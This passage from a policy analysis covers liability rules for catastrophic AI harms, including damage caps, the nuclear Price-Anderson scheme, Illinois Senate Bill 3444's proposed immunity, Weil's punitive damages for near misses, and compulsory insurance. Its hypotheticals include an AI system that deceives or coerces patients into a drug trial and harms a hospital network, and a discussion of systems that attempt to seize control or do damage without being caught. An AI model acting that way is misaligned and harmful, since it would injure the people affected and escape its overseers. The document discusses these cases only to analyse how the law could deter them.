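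Using strict liability for harms that a developer can pay for and negligence for larger ones, as the table suggests, could leave a careful developer better off after a larger accident. A careful developer with $10 billion would owe $9 billion for a $9 billion accident and nothing for a $20 billion one. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this reversal by applying strict liability to the larger harms.

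## Caps on damages and immunity for very large harms

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make it easier to hold developers liable for a catastrophe than for an ordinary accident. Legislatures more often limit what defendants pay in the worst cases, usually to keep insurance affordable or to attract investors to a new industry. The design of such a limit determines how much it weakens the incentive to prevent harm.

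### Three kinds of limit

A cap on total damages sets a maximum, K, for the whole award. A company that causes harm h pays min(h, K), so its payment stops rising at K.

A cap on one kind of damages, usually pain and suffering, does not limit the rest of the award. If F is the victim's financial loss, N is every other loss, and K is the cap, the company pays F + min(N, K). Its payment can still rise without limit, but once N reaches K, it rises only with the financial loss.

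If the company has immunity above a threshold T, it pays in full for any harm smaller than T and nothing for a harm of T or more.

The table compares a $500 million cap on total damages with immunity for harms of $1 billion or more, assuming the company is liable and could afford every payment.

| Harm | Payment with no limit | Payment with the cap | Payment with the immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
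| $900 million | $900 million | $500 million | $900 million |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $500 million | $0 |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $500 million | $0 |

If damages are capped at $900 million or less, a company has no financial reason to prefer a $900 million accident to a $5 billion one. If the company is instead immune from liability for the larger accident but fully liable for the smaller one, it saves $900 million when the larger one happens.

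The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to each victim or to each accident. If it applies to each victim, a company that injures ten people can owe ten times the limit, so it still has a reason to injure fewer. If it applies to the whole accident, additional victims don't increase what the company owes once the total reaches the limit.

### Caps on pain and suffering

Feldman (1997), in *Harm and Money*, counted 23 American states that limited damages for pain and suffering, 16 of them only in medical malpractice cases. Most of these limits were between $250,000 and $500,000. A few states, including Virginia and Nebraska, capped the total damages in malpractice cases instead.

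Some economists defend these limits by extending the insurance argument against paying for a lost life. They argue that rational people would not insure against pain either. Feldman rejects this theory. She notes that even its supporters accept that removing damages for pain would weaken deterrence, and that they propose fines, safety laws or other measures to make up for it.

These caps also change what a death costs compared with an injury. The next table uses the example of the woman with a family again and applies a $250,000 cap to everything except financial losses. The last two rows add $6 million for the value of her own life, as the reformers discussed earlier propose.

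| | Killed | Survives, needs lifelong care |
|---|---|---|
| Financial losses | $760,000 | $4,450,000 |
| Other losses | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total without a cap | $1,060,000 | $5,450,000 |
| Total with the cap | $1,010,000 | $4,700,000 |
| Total with $6 million for the lost life, no cap | $7,060,000 | $5,450,000 |
| Total with $6 million for the lost life and the cap | $1,010,000 | $4,700,000 |

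Under current rules, the cap slightly narrows the gap between the injury and death awards, because it reduces the injury award more. But it would completely cancel the reform of paying for the lost life. With that reform, the death would cost $1.61 million more than the injury if there were no cap, but $3.69 million less with the cap. A state that wanted to compensate for the loss of life itself would therefore have to exempt those damages from its cap.

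A $250,000 cap on noneconomic damages would also have removed almost all of the $59 million awarded for the parents' suffering in the *Benavides* verdict against Tesla, even if the cap applied to each parent separately. It would not have affected the injured man's damages for medical costs and lost earnings.

Some states treat deaths and injuries differently. When Feldman wrote, Kansas capped non-financial damages at $100,000 for a wrongful death but $250,000 for a malpractice injury, while Utah's constitution prohibited caps on damages for deaths but not for injuries. Since 2023, California's cap on non-financial malpractice damages has been higher for deaths than for injuries, starting at $500,000 and $350,000. The higher cap gives defendants more reason to prevent deaths, but the $150,000 difference is small compared with the cost of lifelong care for an injured survivor.

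If total damages were instead capped at $1 million per victim, the maker of the dangerous machine described earlier would owe the same amount for killing the woman as for disabling her. Adding a guard that turned a death into a disabling injury would no longer lose the maker money, but it wouldn't save any either, so the maker would still have no reason to pay for the guard.

### Evidence from medical malpractice

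American states adopted malpractice caps at different times, which lets researchers compare them with states that did not. The results are mixed.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, measured preventable hospital injuries in five states that capped non-financial damages between 2003 and 2006. After the caps, these injuries, such as objects left inside patients after surgery and bloodstream infections from catheters, gradually became more common than in the comparison states. Even injuries that seldom lead to lawsuits increased, which suggests that hospitals relaxed their safety efforts in general rather than calculating the cost of each kind of mistake.

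Currie and MacLeod (2008) studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001 in *First Do No Harm?* and found that caps on non-financial damages increased both complications of labour and caesarean sections. A reform that limited claimants' ability to collect the whole award from one wealthy defendant reduced both. One explanation is that when each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, a careless doctor can rely less on the hospital to pay.

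Other studies found little or no effect on patients' safety. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, found that reforms that directly reduced liability, including caps, lowered medical spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no decline in the quality of hospital care after states adopted caps, but quality seemed to improve when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care.

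*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Frakes and Gruber, found a similarly small effect from full immunity. Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals but can sue over treatment in civilian ones. Immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

Caps are likely to have small effects in medicine because insurers pay most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premiums often depend more on specialty and location than on past mistakes. Malpractice is also a form of negligence, so even low awards can make care worthwhile. AI developers carry little insurance compared with the harm they might cause, so they could respond more strongly to a cap than doctors do. None of these studies tests how a company prepares for an accident with thousands of victims.

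### How the United States limits nuclear liability

The main American example of a cap on damages for a disaster is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Nuclear plant owners pay for damage to the public in layers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
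|---|---|---|
| First | An insurance policy that the owner must buy for each site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above this | Congress decides whether to provide more | Not fixed |

The industry's total liability for an accident at one reactor is therefore about $16.3 billion. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the second-layer payments to about $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting them all would take more than six years.

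In return for the limit, owners accept broader liability below it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they must take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public. Under this rule, called exclusive liability, the owner pays even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was at fault or prove that it was careless.

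The scheme guarantees victims a large sum, but the owner of the damaged reactor pays little of it. Suppose an accident at a company's only reactor does $5 billion of damage. Insurance covers the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors, including the company, each pay about $47 million per reactor to cover the rest. Each further dollar of damage costs the company about one cent until its share reaches $165.9 million, including the surcharge, after which it pays nothing more.

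The company still has strong reasons to prevent a meltdown, because it could lose the reactor and its licence. It must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up the site, but that insurance does not cover those losses. However, the losses depend mostly on what happens to the plant, not on how many neighbours the radiation harms. Sharing the bill also gives other owners a reason to watch the company's safety.

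No American accident has reached the second layer. The largest payments, about $71 million including legal costs, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors at one site, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of that damage.

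### The dispute over the nuclear subsidy

Critics call the limit on nuclear companies' liability a subsidy because the companies don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office measures the subsidy as the difference between the premiums for full coverage and for coverage up to the limit. When the limit was about $10 billion, the office said the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

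Other estimates are much higher. Grist reports one from the US Energy Information Administration of roughly $30 million per reactor per year, in 1991 dollars. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated the subsidy from the premiums nuclear companies paid. But Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

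The estimates vary partly because nobody knows how likely a huge accident is. An accident causing $100 billion of damage would exceed the current limit by about $84 billion. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident every year, the expected uncovered damage would be $8.4 million per reactor per year, compared with $84,000 if the chance were 1 in a million.

Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme for AI, adds that the government has made a modest profit from it. But the government would lose money only after an accident far larger than any so far, so its profit to date doesn't show that it charges enough for the risk.

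Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors can generally choose worthwhile projects if they face the full consequences of their decisions. The Price-Anderson limit on nuclear liability prevents this for the largest accidents, because an owner pays no more for a $90 billion accident than for a $17 billion one. If the subsidy created by the limit is small, the limit probably does little to distort the choice between nuclear power and other energy, but it still removes an incentive to keep a very bad accident from getting worse.

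### A nuclear model for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The rules would cover "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the involvement of biological weapons or critical infrastructure.

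For such events, developers would have limited, strict and exclusive liability, much as reactor owners do. They would lose most defences based on what the claimant did, but could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

Developers would also have to buy insurance for this liability. Trout argues that without a cap, developers could not afford the premiums, because the risks are so large and uncertain. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and stop one disaster from producing claims on many policies, so insurers could offer more cover.

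Trout argues that insolvency already limits what a developer can lose, in reply to the objection that a cap makes developers less careful. A cap set well above what developers could pay themselves, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore increase the amount at stake.

The developer in the earlier example has $5 billion, and its model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without insurance, it spends $10 million on the basic safety regime. The next table shows its costs if the law caps its liability at $50 billion and requires insurance for the full amount, and the insurer charges exactly the expected payment.

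| Safety regime | Cost of safety | Risk | Premium for $50 billion of cover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $500 million | $510 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $250 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $50 million | $250 million |

The developer now chooses the comprehensive regime, which is also best for society. A cap at a quarter of the possible harm is enough here, but only because the insurer can see which regime the developer uses and price it accurately.

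Trout's reply works only if the cap is higher than what the developer could otherwise lose. He suggests that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers take more care, and would only make them do less. That figure would have been high for an AI company in 2024. But in May 2026 investors were reportedly about to value Anthropic at $900 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. If a $200 billion cap let the company survive a disaster that would otherwise ruin it, its owners would have less to lose than they do now.

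It isn't always bad if developers do less. A lower cap makes more releases profitable, including some that aren't worth the risk to other people. Trout answers that advanced AI may bring large benefits that its developers aren't paid for, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable. The same disagreement over outside benefits divides supporters of strict liability from supporters of negligence.

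Once harm exceeds the cap, the developer again pays the same amount however large the harm is. Trout (2024) suggests in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure the risks that private insurers cannot cover and charge developers a fee that reflects those risks. In the earlier choice between a limited and a wide release, a $100 million cap would make the expected liability $1 million for both. If the government also charged $4 million for the risk above the cap, the wide release would cost the developer $5 million, which equals its expected harm.

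Such a fee would restore the incentive to prefer the smaller disaster. Because the developer pays it in advance, it could even cover disasters that leave nobody to sue. But the fee would be difficult to set, because officials would have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and an error would make the release look too cheap or too expensive. Trout would return some of the money to the industry to fund research into reducing these risks.

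### The immunity proposed in Illinois

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have gone much further than a cap. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. A frontier developer that met certain conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms" at all. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train.

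A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially helped to cause in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Under the text, the size threshold applies to weapons cases too, although some news reports treated weapons as a separate trigger.

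To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. These publication requirements don't apply if the developer reasonably expects the model to be no more dangerous than one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements or by letting a US federal agency test its models.

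These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol need only summarize the developer's tests, thresholds and precautions at a high level, and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. Developers may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. Immunity does not depend on following the protocol after release, although much of the danger could arise then. The federal agency must be able to test the models, but the developer keeps its immunity whatever the tests find.

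A careful developer already owes nothing under a negligence rule, so the immunity would mainly protect developers that were careless but not reckless. For them, a worse accident could cost less. Suppose each victim's claim is worth $5 million. An incident that seriously injures 99 people costs the developer $495 million, while one that seriously injures 100 costs it nothing. The same drop occurs when property damage reaches $1 billion. The bill also doesn't specify whether the 100 victims must come from a single incident, which could lead to disputes about whether to combine the victims of several smaller incidents.

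The 100-victim threshold could affect decisions about safety equipment, even though no developer could aim for exactly that many victims. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attacking a hospital network and seriously injuring 300 people. A containment system would reduce the number injured to 60, preventing $12 million of expected harm. The developer would be immune and owe nothing without the system, but would face $3 million in expected liability with it, so a company that considered only damages would leave the system out even if it were free.

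The exception for recklessness would prevent the most blatant abuse. A developer that watched an attack spread and delayed stopping it until the hundredth victim would probably lose its immunity, and so might one whose internal documents showed that it had left out containment to avoid liability. But the exception would be harder to apply to a developer that simply never invested in containment. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), thinks proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard.

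The immunity would also begin at a level of harm that large developers can afford to pay for. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors exceeded the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage, and such companies would become unable to pay for further harm only at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. For harms between the threshold and that point, the bill would remove a financial incentive to prevent greater damage.

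### The case for the Illinois bill

OpenAI testified in support of the bill, which Cunningham called "an initiative of OpenAI". A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The company also argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

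The bill could have encouraged useful disclosure. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million for critical harms without the immunity, and publishing a protocol and a report costs $1 million. It would publish them even if no law required it to. This matters most for a developer that would otherwise disclose nothing. But the developer gives up little in exchange for the immunity, and once it has published the documents, the prospect of damages gives it no reason to make critical harms less likely.

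A safe harbour could reward disclosure without this problem. For example, a law could halve the damages for developers that met its conditions, whatever the size of the harm. In the hospital example, the expected liability would then be $7.5 million without the containment system and $1.5 million with it. The developer would have a reason both to publish its protocol and to contain the attack.

The Illinois bill also compares poorly with the liability rules for nuclear power. Reactor owners have their liability capped, but they must give up most of their defences and guarantee billions of dollars for victims. The bill required no insurance and created no fund. People injured in a critical harm would have had no claim against a qualifying developer, and the criminal who used the model could rarely compensate them.

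Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil told Munis that it was "pretty indefensible" to offer almost complete protection in return for such a weak requirement. In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for OpenAI, told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the immunity and had backed the bill because of its approach to safety standards, Transformer reported.

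The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records no vote on Senate Bill 3444, which the Senate sent back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois instead enacted Senate Bill 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. It requires independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators amended the bill to clarify that it creates no civil liability, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. That wording gives victims no new claims, but it doesn't take away existing ones, as the immunity in Senate Bill 3444 would.

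## Punitive damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance

Courts cannot collect $200 billion from a developer worth $5 billion, but the law could charge the developer for the risk before a catastrophe happens. To do this, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the danger, and that developers be required to buy insurance whose price rises with the risk.

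### Paying for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the developer couldn't have been confident, when it released the system, that any misbehaviour would stay this limited. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for both the injuries and the catastrophe it risked.

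He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each claimant would receive punitive damages of

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for courts to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.
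- EP is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harm.

Suppose the trial system had a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, so N is $200 million. It also deceived some patients and, because of a simple arithmetic fault, gave others the wrong dose. The deception and the dosing errors each caused $50 million of injuries. Preventing deception would reduce the risk of a catastrophe much more than fixing the arithmetic would.

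| | Deceived patients | Patients given the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $50 million | $50 million |
| Elasticity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Punitive damages | $180 million | $20 million |
| Punitive damages for a patient with $1 million of injuries | $3.6 million | $0.4 million |

The punitive damages total $200 million, the expected harm from the catastrophe. A precaution that halved the risk of catastrophe would save the developer $100 million, even if it prevented none of the patients' injuries. Fixing only the arithmetic would save the developer $50 million in compensation but nothing in punitive damages, because the deceived patients would then receive the whole $200 million. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

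### How many near misses the proposal needs

If a near miss might never happen, the award has to be larger when it does. Suppose the trial system has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of injuries and otherwise injures no one. The expected compensable harm is $5 million. Using that figure for CT gives punitive damages of $2 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so it expects to pay $200 million, which is the right amount. If the court used the actual $50 million of injuries, the award would be $200 million and the developer would expect to pay only $20 million. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which would make the award too small in this case.

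In general, if near misses are k times as common as a catastrophe that does harm H, each near miss must cost the developer H/k, and the developer must be able to pay that amount. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At that limit, punitive damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe if there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, and a $100 billion one if there were ten.

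Extinction would be much harder to cover with punitive damages. At $6 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $48 quadrillion. Damages of $10 billion per near miss would add up to that only if there were 4.8 million near misses for every extinction. Even if a developer could pay $1 trillion each time, there would have to be 48,000. Punitive damages could therefore make a developer take some account of the risk of extinction, but probably not full account.

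Filan worries that a very capable system might either behave well or do serious damage without getting caught, with no near misses in between. Weil answers that some systems would try to seize control and fail, while others would have goals too narrow or short-term for them to hide what they had done. He adds that near misses don't have to happen, as long as developers expect them. He would consider requiring government approval before release if there were good reason to think near misses were rare.

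### Suppressed incidents and uncertain estimates

A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil told Filan he worries about this. His formula partly addresses the problem. If a filter prevents 90% of the injuries in the first example but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, compensatory damages fall from $100 million to $10 million. Punitive damages stay at $200 million, because the formula now adds $20 in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation instead of $2.

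But if the filter prevents every injury, the punitive damages fall to zero. The developer would save $200 million by eliminating the last few injuries, even though the catastrophe would be just as likely as before. Weighting by elasticity doesn't solve this, because it only determines how the punitive damages are divided among the claimants. If every injury had the same elasticity, even a very low one, EP/EA would equal 1 and the weighting would have no effect.

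The size of the award also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would justify $48 billion in punitive damages, while a one-in-a-billion risk would justify $48 million. Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other disputes over damages. He suggests that evaluators study each route to catastrophe separately, judging whether the system could take it and how likely it would be to. Jurors would have to avoid raising the estimate just because the system later failed.

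Weil argues that juries can make large errors as long as they are right on average, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. But this works only if the developer can afford the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer worth $10 billion would pay $5.5 billion on average, because it can't pay the last $9 billion of the larger award.

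In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. That is true, but some policies can work with a rougher estimate. A regulator can justify requiring a $10 million test whether it prevents $48 million or $48 billion of expected harm, whereas a court has to choose a specific amount of damages. However, as Weil told Filan, the regulator also has to know which precautions work.

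The economist Robin Hanson has instead proposed a fixed formula, in which punitive damages rise with the number of danger signs present in an incident. Weil finds this arbitrary, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree, but he accepts that a legislature could write a good formula into law to make awards more predictable.

### Legal obstacles to the punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless would not owe them. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued in the 1990s that courts should use punitive damages to make up for cases in which injurers escape liability, but courts did not adopt their approach. Many people see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behaviour and would find it unfair to impose them on a company that had tried to be careful. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change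 the rule themselves.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards significantly above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The $200 million award in the first example is twice the compensatory damages, but the $2 billion award for the rarer accident is 40 times the compensatory damages. The limit is therefore most likely to block the award when near misses are rare, which is when the proposal requires the largest awards.

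In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Charging a developer for a risk to the whole world could conflict with that ruling. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives Weil's proposal some support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

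State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement. Weil thinks a statute would also address one constitutional concern by warning developers in advance. But a warning alone may not justify an award 40 times the compensatory damages.

### How a premium changes the developer's choice

With compulsory insurance, the developer pays for the risk whether or not a near miss happens. An insurer also has its own money at stake, so it may take a risk seriously when the developer does not. Weil proposes that the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was still proposing this alongside punitive damages in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

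In the earlier example, the $5 billion developer chose the comprehensive safety regime once it had to insure $50 billion of liability. The next table shows what happens when the insurer can see less of what the developer does. In each case, the premium equals what the insurer expects to pay.

| What the insurer can see | Premium for $50 billion of cover | Regime the developer chooses | Risk of catastrophe |
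|---|---|---|---|
| Which regime the developer uses | From $50 million for the comprehensive regime to $1 billion for none | Comprehensive | 0.1% |
| Only whether it has a safety regime | $500 million with one, $1 billion without | Basic | 1% |
| Nothing | $1 billion in every case | None | 2% |

Without insurance, the developer chose the basic regime, which left a 1% risk. If the insurer can't observe safety at all, insurance doubles that risk because the developer no longer has its own assets at stake, a problem economists call moral hazard.

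Even this premium could prevent a harmful release. A developer would not pay $1 billion for insurance to release a model that would earn $300 million. Trout similarly argues that crude premiums, based on facts such as the size of a company's operations, can discourage companies from taking on too much risky activity, even though they may not make each release safer.

Insurers also need enough capital to pay claims. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. If the $5 billion developer faced uncapped liability and bought $20 billion of accurately priced insurance on top of its own assets, it would act as if it had $25 billion at stake. That is enough for it to choose the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one. With $2 billion of insurance, it would still choose the basic regime.

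### What Trout recommends

Trout expected insolvency to be the main reason for compulsory insurance, but concluded that it was not. An extra $20 billion of cover would matter to a small developer but not much to Alphabet or Microsoft. He thinks other problems are at least as serious. Developers are racing for customers, competitors can copy safety research that one company paid for, and founders may be overconfident. An insurer could help by funding shared research and refusing to cover companies that skip basic precautions.

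Trout contrasts two kinds of insurance mandate. The worse one requires many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms, but lets insurers exclude catastrophes and lets the largest developers insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own. It would add little, because these developers would pay premiums to their own subsidiaries and the worst risks would stay uninsured.

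The better mandate would apply only to the few most advanced developers and to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a minimum of about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it does not own. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Trout expects that few insurers would offer more than $500 million voluntarily. Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could force insurers to share the risk in an arrangement like the nuclear insurance pool.

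In the example above, $2 billion of cover was too little for the premium alone to change the developer's choice. The case for Trout's mandate therefore depends mainly on whether the insurer would inspect developers and set conditions.

Insurers can also save money without preventing harm, for example by helping a developer destroy evidence of carelessness or build a stronger legal defence. Trout adds that under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers the whole industry might resist higher safety standards, because they would make more of its customers liable. He therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld points out a drawback of that combination, which is that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and people pay for this duplication through higher prices.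 This objection is weaker against a mandate limited to catastrophes, because Trout finds that most of the economy has no cover for them.

### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

The best evidence for a mandate comes from Boomhower's study of the Texas insurance requirement for oil and gas producers. Insurers set premiums partly according to a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage. After the rule took effect in 2001, small drillers violated water-protection rules less often, while large drillers' violations did not noticeably change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This fits the theory, because large drillers already had enough assets to pay for the damage they caused. Some of the improvement came because the small drillers with the worst records left the market.

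Underground fuel tanks provide evidence on how insurers should set premiums. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* describes how the state funds that paid for leaks in Michigan and Illinois had become insolvent by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, so tank owners had to buy commercial insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that Michigan's change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years. Tank owners had cover both before and after the change, so the study is better evidence for pricing by risk than for making insurance compulsory.

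Insurers in both industries could learn from many similar wells or tanks. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI catastrophes, because serious accidents are rare. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect plants, and it adjusts premiums based on what they find. However, these engineers inspect a mature technology that changes slowly.

Trout also reviews how insurers have priced other catastrophes. Insurers have generally coped with dangers they had thought about, even when the probabilities were uncertain, but suffered ruinous losses from those they had overlooked. For example, they had not priced terrorism properly before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and afterwards many stopped covering it until the government intervened.

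### What insurers offered for AI in 2026

In 2026, most insurance for AI agents was "silent", meaning that it came from general policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Trout lists three kinds that might pay:

- professional liability insurance, if an agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code;
- general liability insurance, if an AI system in a physical product injures someone;
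- some cyber insurance, if an agent creates a security hole.

Insurers can dispute these claims, although courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour. Many policies also exclude war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover several of the disasters a mandate would target.

Silent cover gives companies little reason to be careful, because the premium doesn't depend on how they use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by Trout with contributors from insurers and AI companies, contrasts two surveys. In one, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

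Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general policies, while start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offer dedicated cover or help other insurers price it, according to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI. Insurers selling separate policies could charge safer companies lower premiums. But if exclusions spread faster than new policies, more companies will have no insurance for their AI.

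*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that companies could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Its lead author's employer would profit from that market, but the report describes serious obstacles. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. An insurer that sold 1,000 businesses $10 million of cover each would pay $100 million in a normal year if 1% of them made full claims. It would owe $3 billion if a fault in one widely used model led to 300 full claims at once.

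AI capabilities also change faster than insurers can collect loss data. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurance will do much for AI safety. As Trout explains, they draw on the record of cyber insurers and expect insurers to struggle to tell safer developers from riskier ones. If they are right, AI insurance will resemble the bottom rows of the table above more than the top row.

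Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would carry an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. That would match the expected losses only if the insurer had to pay the full amount about once every 10 to 17 years. The premium probably reflects the insurer's uncertainty more than the developer's precautions, so a safer developer might not get much of a discount.

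### Personal liability for directors and officers

The law could also make the people who run a company pay damages themselves. They can lose their own savings even if the company is insolvent, and a manager might care more about that than about a loss to shareholders. In the United States, officers are already liable for wrongs they personally commit or direct, and families suing Character.AI have also brought claims against its founders.

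But individuals have much less money than companies. Suppose an executive who owns 10% of the $5 billion developer would also have to pay $100 million personally after a catastrophe. Moving from the basic to the comprehensive safety regime would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, reducing the executive's expected liability by $0.9 million. But it would cost the company $145 million more than it saved in expected damages, and the executive would bear $14.5 million of that through their shares. Personal liability would have more influence on a salaried safety manager with few shares, provided that manager had the power to delay a release.

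Directors usually face even less risk. They owe their duty of oversight to the company, so shareholders, not the injured people, normally sue to enforce it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires proof of bad faith, such as making no attempt to monitor a major danger or knowingly ignoring warnings. Damages depend on the company's loss, so directors of a $5 billion company would owe no more for a $200 billion catastrophe than for one barely large enough to bankrupt it.

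Insurance often covers directors' liability too. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a shareholder suit over their oversight of the 737 MAX, after two of the planes had crashed and killed 346 people. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. A legislature could ban such insurance for reckless decisions about AI, which would put more of the directors' own money at stake. The ban could also make directors reject useful releases, since they would bear a large personal loss if a release went wrong but receive only a small part of the benefit if it went well.

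## Why liability can discourage looking for danger

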